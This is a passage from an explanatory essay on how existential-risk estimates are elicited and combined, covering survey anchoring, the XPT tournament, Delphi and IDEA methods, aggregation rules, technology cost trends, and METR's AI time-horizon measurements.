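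The estimate fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, although the follow-up contained no new information about the risk. The experts and superforecasters in the tournament differed by a factor of only six on the same question.

### Percentages and odds

Much of the fall is probably due to anchoring, the tendency to keep an uncertain estimate close to a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes an experiment in which people watched a roulette wheel and then estimated how many African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. In the institute's follow-up, the lightning and the newborn president could have pulled answers towards one in millions. But titotal points out that asking for percentages may raise answers,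 because the percentages people see in daily life are nearly always between 1 and 100. The way the question was asked may therefore have influenced the 5% estimate as much as the 1 in 15 million.

Some respondents may also have held the same opinion both times. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely has to choose a number that seems to fit that opinion. "2%" sounds small, while "1 in 50" sounds alarming, though they are the same probability. If so, the survey measured a vague attitude fairly well but was a very poor measure of the probability respondents would assign to extinction.

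The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. Separating them would take four groups of respondents, one for each combination of format and rare or everyday examples. If people who saw the lightning example and answered in percentages still gave about 5%, the format would be responsible.

People can also overstate small probabilities because they want to seem modest. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes says there is a 5% chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high. Most events a person could describe will never happen, so knowing nothing about an event is no reason to give it at least a 5% chance.

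Other wordings raise different problems. The XPT defined extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. In a comment on a post about the tournament, Vasco Grilo suggested that many forecasters were instead imagining the death of 99% to 99.99% of humanity, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million survivors out of eight billion people. He proposed also asking about several intermediate levels of loss, so that forecasters would notice how much worse a catastrophe must be to meet the definition. In the AI Impacts survey, some questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than people at every task. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined to take part after reading the questions, partly because of this assumption.

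Better question formats can help. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild controlled what information each person saw, so they knew the right answers. Ordinary people could be very accurate, but their accuracy depended strongly on the method. They did better when they drew a whole distribution on a screen than when they answered a direct question about a single statistic. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared a blank box with a visual scale from 0% to 100%, and with a version that magnified the part a person clicked on. Both scales reduced the number of people who answered exactly 0%, 50% or 100%, especially among those less comfortable with numbers. These studies show that the format of a question matters, but they concern everyday quantities and health, so they don't show which format would produce accurate estimates of extinction risk.

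### Are experts affected as much?

The effect is probably smaller among the tournament's participants. Most of the experts had thought about these risks before, and many already had a number in mind. Superforecasters regularly work with probabilities and should notice that 0.1% and 1 in 1,000 are the same. They also gave answers far below 1% when asked for percentages, with a median of 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030.

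That last point is weaker than it looks. The public gave a median of 0.001% for the same question, also in percentages, so people willing to write a tiny percentage can still be affected by the format.

Even a much smaller effect on experts would matter. The public's estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, or about 5.8 orders of magnitude. If the AI experts were a tenth as susceptible, measured in orders of magnitude, their 3% would become about 0.8%, which would leave the case for taking AI seriously much as it was. If they were half as susceptible, it would become about 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, which would change the case completely. An experiment on experts could settle how susceptible they are fairly cheaply, and it seems one of the more useful things anyone could do for the subject.

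*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), written with the institute's staff, explains that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once asked to think about it. The institute proposed two tests of skilled, well-paid forecasters. One would check whether their judgements of very small probabilities contradict each other. The other would use simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. The institute was also trying out comparisons, in which a forecaster says whether a risk is higher or lower than that of, say, a lightning strike.

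The results would matter for policy. Morris describes an argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001% (one in 100 million), governments should treat a forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%, and be much more cautious about new technology. A reader, Stan Pinsent, replied that the error is probably mostly in the other direction, with people saying 0.001% when they mean any very small chance, because they seldom think about chances as small as one in 100 million.

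Forecasters can at least distinguish somewhat larger probabilities. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, helped to find that forecasts lose accuracy when they are made less precise. In an account published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, he says precision helped most with very small probabilities. But his example of a difference worth preserving is 5% versus 2%, and checking one-in-a-million forecasts in the same way would require millions of resolved questions.

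### Procedures for questioning experts

Researchers have developed several procedures to reduce particular errors in expert judgement. Beard and colleagues want people who study existential risk to use them more, especially the Delphi method.

In a Delphi study, experts first answer alone and give their reasons. The organisers then send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and each expert can revise. This usually happens two or three times. Anonymity should stop people from deferring to a famous colleague, and the exchange of reasons should remove disagreements caused only by people understanding a question differently. But the spread of answers can also act as an anchor. Experts who move towards the median after seeing it may have learned something or may just have conformed to the group, so a narrower range is not in itself evidence of accuracy.

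The IDEA protocol, which came out of conservation biology, adds open discussion. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then says how likely it is that the truth lies within the range.
2. The group sees everyone's answers and discusses the differences with a facilitator, who makes sure that people mean the same thing by the question.
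3. Each expert gives a second estimate in private, with no pressure to agree.
4. The organiser combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them.

Asking people for low and high extremes before their best guess counters overconfidence, because they have to think of reasons why the value might be low or high. On questions with known answers, estimates made after considering the extremes tend to be better than those made before. For extinction risk, nobody can check whether the true value falls within anyone's range.

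The mathematician Roger Cooke's method addresses a different problem, that some experts judge uncertainty much better than others. The organiser adds test questions from the same field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. The truth should fall between the low and high values nine times in ten. If one expert's ranges contain the truth on 18 of 20 test questions and another's on only nine, the second expert will get almost no weight, however confident or eminent. Among experts who pass this test, those with narrower ranges get more weight because their answers are more informative.

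Cooke and others have checked the method by using some of the test questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the combined forecast. The weighted forecast usually does better than a plain average. For existential risk, it is hard to find test questions that are close enough to the real one. We can test how well an influenza expert predicts next winter's hospital admissions, but it's unclear how much we can infer from that about the same expert's judgement of an engineered pandemic that kills everyone.

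All three procedures rely on experts wanting to be accurate. Tournaments normally pay for accuracy, which doesn't work for a question about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring instead. The organiser sets up groups of strong forecasters that can't communicate with each other, and pays each member according to how well they predict the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the others to work carefully towards the truth has no better strategy than to do the same. The paper also suggests using the method to judge explanations and policies.

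The XPT used reciprocal scoring, and also rewarded accurate forecasts of intermediate steps, such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange. *The Extinction Tournament*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes reciprocal scoring as a validated technique, but it can only be validated on questions whose answers become known. When nobody will ever know the answer, forecasters can also earn the reward by guessing which number everyone will consider respectable. If both groups share a bias, they will predict each other's forecasts well even though those forecasts are wrong.

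Prediction markets fail in a more basic way, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. A contract that pays $100 after extinction will therefore trade at close to zero, whatever traders believe. A contract that pays $100 if humanity survives has a similar problem, because it pays in every future in which its owner could spend the money. Its price would depend on how much traders discount later payments, and hardly at all on how likely they think extinction is.

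A loan avoids part of the problem, because a worried person can borrow money now and promise to repay it with extra interest if the world still exists. But an extinction risk of 0.2% a year would justify only about 0.2 percentage points of extra interest, which would be hard to detect because interest rates differ for many other reasons.

### A Delphi study of AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent Delphi study in this area, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. In the second and third rounds, participants saw charts of the previous answers and the anonymous comments before deciding whether to revise their answers.

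The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They answered only for risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They answered twice, once assuming that governments and companies add no new AI-specific precautions, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

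| Risk | Catastrophe within five years, no new precautions | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are means. Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks were at 10% or more. With precautions, five were still above 10% and none was below 5%.

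The numbers are so high in large part because the threshold is low. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. COVID-19 easily passed the threshold for deaths. The XPT's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 times as many people, and Saeri and colleagues note that comparable tournament forecasts for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Most of the harms the Delphi participants counted would not threaten human survival.

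The financial threshold also shows how much a scale can depend on its designers' choices. It was originally $10 billion. In pilot tests the researchers found that some AI-related harms already cost more than that every year, so they raised it to $100 billion. The level below still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion didn't fit any level.

The percentages don't combine easily either. If the 24 risks were independent, the figures without new precautions would imply at least an 89% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference, because the risks are probably correlated and the study didn't ask about the combined chance. The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both the first and second rows of the table. If the risks overlapped completely, the combined chance could be as low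 as the largest single figure, about 22%.

The answer format may also have raised the estimates. Someone with no idea how to distribute 100 points over five levels might give 20 to each, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Even a token one or two points for the top level means an estimate of 1% or 2%. It's hard to know how much this mattered, but all 24 risks got at least 5%, even with precautions, as one would expect if many people spread their points out. In the study's favour, Saeri and colleagues report that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude.

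Experts agreed well on who is most exposed to AI risks and who should deal with them, but after the rounds they still diverged sharply on how much probability to put on the worst, catastrophic level. The procedure made it easy for participants to keep their earlier answers, which were already filled in at the start of each new round.

The ranking changed when participants were instead asked to pick the three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth out of 24 on that question, but twentieth by estimated severity. This is partly because everyone could choose any risk as a top concern, while only people who claimed expertise in a risk estimated its severity. Those people may also worry about that risk more than others do, which could raise the severity estimates for all the risks.

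### Why discussion did not bring people together

The XPT was a stronger test of the effect of discussion than the Delphi study, because it paid people to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process designed to reward explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Each team wrote the best case for its median forecast and the arguments for higher and lower ones, and the tournament produced more than five million words. The organisers expected the two sides to converge, but the gap hardly narrowed on the questions that divided people most, such as extinction from AI by 2100.

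Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. They think it makes more sense if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, and felt freer to do so in longer-range forecasts because any embarrassment was further off. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

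This explanation is plausible, but people who think the danger will come with much more capable AI would produce the same pattern, giving ordinary forecasts for the next few years and high ones for later, whether or not they fear embarrassment. People who reason perfectly can also still disagree widely after seeing the same evidence if their initial estimates were very different. Suppose one person puts a risk at 0.1% and another at 10%, and both see evidence that is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first should move to 0.3% and the second to 25%, which widens the gap in percentage points.

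Most participants seem to have given almost no weight to the other side's judgement, which is harder to excuse. If an intelligent person has studied the same question for months and reached a very different answer, that is some evidence that one's own answer is wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group of 22 participants and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The concerned side, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical side, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about a 170-fold difference.

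The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about 2100. Again neither side moved much. Learning the answer to the best question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the two sides. This was partly because they expected similar things to happen before 2030. They disagreed about how quickly AI would gain dangerous abilities after that and how well people would respond. These differences reflected a more general disagreement about how far to trust a theoretical argument for catastrophe when history has mostly been one of slow change and successful adaptation.

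The sceptics and the concerned side gave fairly close estimates, 30% and 40%, when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including large falls in population or very low wellbeing. A single question about 2100 therefore hides how much of the dispute is about timing, and about whether a bad outcome would be as complete as an existential catastrophe.

Adversarial collaborations on any subject often fail to convert opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one described some change in belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. They seldom gave up their original theory, but they often came away with a better idea of when it held. By that standard, locating the disagreement about AI was a normal success, even though the estimates hardly changed.

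Morris describes stricter rules that the institute was developing for such debates. Before replying, each side must show that it understands an opponent's argument, for example by presenting it so well that a listener can't tell which side the speaker is on. Both sides must also agree in advance which near-term events would change their estimates. These rules should remove misunderstandings, but they may not help much if people already understand each other and start from different views of how the world works.

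### Combining the answers

When people still disagree at the end, someone has to decide how to summarise their answers. If three people put a risk at 0.001%, 1% and 50%, the mean is 17% and the median is 1%.

A third rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three answers correspond to odds of about 0.00001, 0.0101 and 1. Multiplying these together and taking the cube root gives about 0.00466, which converts back to a probability of about 0.46% (0.00466 ÷ 1.00466). The same three opinions can therefore yield 17%, 1% or 0.46%, depending on the rule.

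The rules also respond to different changes:

| The three answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001%, 1%, 50% | 17% | 1% | 0.46% |
| 0.000001%, 1%, 50% | 17% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 0.001%, 1%, 90% | 30% | 1% | 0.96% |

The mean is right if exactly one of the three people has the correct probability and we have no idea which. There is then a one in three chance that the risk is 50%, and that possibility should dominate our planning. But nearly all of the 17% comes from the person who said 50%, so anyone who uses the mean should be ready to say why that person deserves as much weight as the others.

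The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all three are looking at the same evidence and their errors are as likely to multiply the odds as to divide them. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, it doubles the combined odds too, so it doesn't matter whether the organiser combines the answers before or after the discovery. With the arithmetic mean, combining first and then doubling the odds gives 29%, while doubling each person's odds first gives 23%.

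It is very sensitive to tiny probabilities, which is a serious weakness for this subject. A forecaster who changes an answer from 0.001% to 0.000001% divides the combined odds by ten, and the public survey showed that people's choice between such numbers can depend on the question's wording. A single answer of exactly zero makes the result zero, and several people in the XPT gave that answer.

The median avoids both problems, since it ignores how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on XPT questions that have resolved, taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual participants. This shows that combining answers helps, but not that the median beats the other rules or works as well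 for extinction. The median can also hide a minority who see great danger. If 51 people in 100 say 0.1% and 49 say 50%, the median is 0.1%.

The median, together with the spread of answers, is the easiest summary to defend for reporting what a group thinks. The mean is easier to defend for deciding what to do, provided that the decision-maker considers each forecaster equally credible. The choice of rule matters less when the answers are closer together. For the tournament's medians on extinction from AI, 0.38% and 3%, the mean is 1.7% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.1%. For the 0.12% and 20% in the adversarial collaboration, the mean is 10% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%.

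## What can trends tell us about a technology not yet built?

The two sides in the adversarial collaboration disagreed partly about how quickly AI would gain dangerous abilities, and discussion did little to settle that. But people can measure how quickly a technology develops. Researchers have records of cost and output for dozens of technologies, and many are regular enough to support forecasts with a stated margin of error.

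A trend can inform only part of an estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine costs $1 million today, that its cost has been falling by 30% a year, and that it becomes dangerous once it costs $10,000. If the trend continues, that will happen in about 13 years. Anyone who expects a disaster within five years would need to explain why the cost will fall faster than before, or why the machine becomes dangerous at a higher cost. But we can't use the trend to predict what people will do with the machine once they can afford it.

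Even a very good trend cannot resolve some disagreements about risk. Imagine two people who both see a 20% chance that a dangerous capability will exist by 2040. If it does exist, one puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 5, so their overall estimates are 0.002% and 4%. Both then see a strong trend and raise the 20% to 80%. Their overall estimates rise to 0.008% and 16%, which still differ by a factor of 2,000.

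### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for a more general claim, that the cost of a technology changes by the same percentage every year. The cost after t years is then p₀e^(μt), where p₀ is the initial cost and μ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost. For solar modules, μ is about −0.10, so the cost falls by just under 10% a year.

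In 1936, Theodore Wright linked the cost of aircraft to experience instead. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed share, the learning rate, each time total output to date doubles. If the learning rate is 20%, an item that cost $100 when makers had produced 1,000 of them will cost $80 at 2,000 and $64 at 4,000. Cost is proportional to X^(−b), where X is total output to date, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b).

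Limiting production of a dangerous technology would also slow its progress if Wright's law holds, because progress then depends on how much has been made. Under Moore's law, progress depends on time, so the limit would not slow it.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four others on records of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each law only to data from before a chosen past year, forecasting the later years, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. This is a much harder test than fitting a law to all the data. One law, which combined Moore's and Wright's, fitted past data well, but its forecasts had such large and erratic errors that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

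Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. They performed similarly because, in almost every record, total output grew by a roughly steady percentage each year. Output then doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling and output doubles every three years, cost falls by about 7% a year under either law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that when one law's forecast is too high or too low, the other's is usually off in the same direction and by a similar amount.

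Output seldom fell much in any of these records, so the records are poor evidence about what would happen if governments restricted production. They also exclude technologies that people abandoned early, because Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of data for each one. The tests therefore show that trends are fairly reliable for technologies that lasted at least that long.

### Why forecasts get worse with distance

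Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large an error to expect. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the drift, and n_t is the shock, with standard deviation K. Using logarithms turns equal percentage changes into equal steps.

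Shocks in this model are permanent. If a shortage pushes the cost 10% above the expected level, next year's change starts from that higher level, and the cost has no tendency to return to the old trend line. A forecaster looking τ years ahead must therefore allow for τ future shocks. Because the shocks are independent, they partly cancel, and the expected square of their sum is K²τ.

The forecaster doesn't know the true drift either, and estimates it from the average of m past yearly changes. Any error in that estimate is added to the forecast every year, so after τ years the resulting forecast error is τ times as large. The expected squared error from this source is K²τ²/m after τ years, so a longer record reduces it.

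Adding the two, and correcting for the fact that K is also an estimate from a short record, gives the expected squared error in units of K²:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The square root of this is the typical error, which the table shows as a multiple of K, the typical shock in a single year.

| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
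| 16 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

When a forecast covers as many years as the record behind it, future shocks and uncertainty about the drift contribute equally to the squared error. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the drift contributes more. With seven years of data and a forecast for 2100, it would account for about nine tenths of the squared error. This is a serious problem for estimating existential risk, because the records are often short and the forecasts usually run to the end of the century.

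Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies. Using only five yearly changes at a time, they made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is because shocks tend to come in runs, with good years following good years, so they cancel out less than independent shocks would. Once they allowed for this, the model matched the observed errors well at almost every horizon. Forecasts also improved as the record lengthened, which suggests that the underlying rates were fairly stable.

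The forecast for solar modules was based on 33 yearly changes in cost. It was that the cost would keep falling by about 10% a year, with about a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. This kind of forecast is useful to a planner because it includes the chance that the trend fails.

However, they had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear fall, including nuclear electricity. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use in 1958, on a satellite. By 2013 the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while the cost of nuclear electricity had roughly doubled or tripled. In 1958 no one had a record that could have shown which technology would become cheap.

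A technology that nobody has built has no trend of its own, so a forecaster has to borrow one from something else. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes one way to do this. Researchers ask experts how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising, which experts can judge fairly reliably, and then look up the learning rates of existing technologies with similar traits. In a check on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar cells, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. That is encouraging, but a wide range can overlap with actual costs without being very informative, and machines that nobody has built may not resemble any of these.

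### Trend lines against experts

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests whether experts predict costs better than trend lines do for six energy technologies. It compares experts' past forecasts, and those that Moore's and Wright's laws would have given at the time, with actual costs in 2019.

The trend models did better overall. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Their medians were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study from an Italian climate research centre. Experts often seem overconfident when they forecast technology. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that,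 in reviews of past forecasts, outcomes often fall outside the experts' ranges.

The models and the experts both underestimated progress. For five of the six technologies, their median forecasts for 2019 were higher than the actual cost. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because of a change across the energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces. If so, the six results amount to fewer than six independent tests. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead. Experts can also be too optimistic. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

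When a question is about cost or timing, the trend is a good place to start, and an expert who departs from it should say why. Experts are still needed, because they are often the only source available for new technologies, and no cost curve can replace their judgement of how people will behave.

### The cost of reading DNA

DNA sequencing, or reading the order of the chemical letters in genetic material, improved faster than any other technology in Farmer and Lafond's collection. They had 13 yearly figures, beginning in 2001, for the cost of sequencing a human genome's worth of DNA. The average drift was −0.84, a fall of about 57% a year. The yearly shocks were also the largest in the collection, with a standard deviation, K, of 0.83. The cost would fall by 81% in a year one standard deviation better than average, but by only 1% in a year one standard deviation worse. Farmer and Lafond found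 that technologies that improved faster generally improved less steadily.

Applied to these figures, their formula gives a very uncertain forecast for sequencing. The central forecast is that sequencing becomes about 4,400 times cheaper in ten years, but the typical error is a factor of about 50 in either direction, so the range runs from about 90 times cheaper to more than 200,000 times cheaper. For solar modules, which have a longer and steadier record, the central forecast is that the cost falls to 37% of its starting level over the same period, with a typical error of less than a factor of two. The true margin is wider in both cases because the formula ignores runs of good and bad years.

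Sequencing, which means reading DNA, is also the wrong measure for much of the danger from engineered pandemics. It helps defenders identify a new virus and follow its spread, but someone making a virus from a published genome would need DNA synthesis, which means writing DNA. Farmer and Lafond's collection has no record for synthesis, and the rate for sequencing can't substitute for it because the two processes are different.

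Even a perfect forecast of the cost of DNA synthesis would cover only part of what an attack requires. Farmer and Lafond make a similar point about electricity from coal. The plant and the fuel each account for about 40% of the cost, and the price of coal shows no long-run fall, so even free power plants would lower the total by only about 40%. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a weapons project would spend $100,000 on DNA and $900,000 on skilled staff and laboratories. Free DNA would lower its total by 10%. Whether cheap synthesis makes an attack much more likely depends on whether DNA or skill is the main obstacle, and on how many people want to cause a pandemic. A cost curve therefore can't settle the disagreement between Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and Fodor's estimate of 0.0002%.

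### How long a task can AI complete?

AI capability has no obvious unit like dollars per watt. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, measures it by how long skilled people take to do the tasks that AI can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks, and records how long they take. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
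2. An AI agent, which is a model with tools such as a code editor, attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people need.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The AI's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. A GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

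METR (2026) published new estimates in January, based on 228 tasks. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the doubling time depends heavily on the years included. The table continues each rate from a starting horizon of 12 hours to illustrate how much the choice of years matters, not to forecast the horizon.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
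|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 43 hours | 158 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 83 hours | 570 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 209 hours | 3,600 hours |

After one year, the slowest rate leads to tasks that take about one 40-hour week, and the fastest to tasks that take about five. After two years, the slowest rate leads to tasks that take a month of work, and the fastest to tasks that take nearly two years.

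Every horizon in the last two columns is longer than METR could measure reliably with these tasks. In May 2026 it added a notice that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the human time for 26 of those is an estimate. Estimates below 16 hours also had wide margins. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable model in the January results, METR's estimate was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

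The choice of tasks also affects the rate. With METR's previous set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which would give a one-year figure of 55 hours instead of 83. The new set raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%. In March METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January doubling times are not final.

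Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

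This weakens the case for the fastest rate, because some of the growth since 2024 was on that easy stretch. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes. But growth continued past 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling about every 113 days. Two models with wide margins of error aren't enough to establish a rate, but they suggest that the easy stretch explains only part of the acceleration.

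The newest results come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, a larger study that METR published on 20 November 2026 and that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The results therefore show no sign yet of a general slowdown, although the models did worse on tasks that require judgement.

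### Which years to fit

The choice of years is a problem in every field that uses trends. For crystalline silicon solar modules, *Probabilistic Techno-Economic Assessment of Medium-Scale Photoelectrochemical Fuel Generation Plants* gives a learning rate of 32% for 2006 to 2020 and 25% for the past 40 years. After ten more doublings of output, the first rate would cut the cost to about 2% of its present level, and the second to about 6%.

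Analysts who agree on the learning rate can still make materially different projections. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, compares reasonable ways of applying the same rate. One analyst might count output worldwide, assuming that every maker learns from every other, while another might count each region or design separately.

Farmer and Lafond's results support using the longest record available, as long as the process that produced it hasn't changed. People disagree about whether it changed for AI around 2024. Hindcasting could in principle show which window gives better forecasts, but two years of fast growth allow very few tests. Until more are possible, it seems best to give both rates some weight and accept the wide range that results.

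### When the trend itself changes

Farmer and Lafond's data include several clear breaks, where a cost started falling faster or slower than before. They did not remove these, so their measured errors already include the effects of ordinary breaks. The breaks were not common or large enough to make forecasting useless.

The trend in AI progress might break in a less ordinary way, because AI systems now help to build their successors. In a report of 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports these figures and adds that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI and is confident that faster growth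 in computing power did not cause it.

If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, AI would reach the two-year figures in the table in about one year. Whether it would is very uncertain, because the index measures something different. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders can't examine the case properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The report is a good reason to widen the margin of error on the fast side, but one year of data from one company is too little to establish a new trend.

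There are also reasons to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January figures, puts the recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. A company can increase its spending on this very quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as the budget itself.

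The record can't show where growth will end. A logistic curve eventually levels off, but in its early years it looks almost the same as an exponential. METR has not fitted a logistic curve because, with no slowdown in the data, tiny differences between measurements would produce very different ceilings. A forecaster who expects a ceiling needs other evidence, such as limits on electricity or money.

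### From a benchmark to a danger

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Most real work is messier, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. The November study included some tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

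In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations imply. Four months is a short record, and staff may not give AI the longest tasks it could manage. Still, data from real work are more relevant than a benchmark, and they give good reason to doubt that AI with a 200-hour horizon on METR's tasks could complete five weeks of real research.

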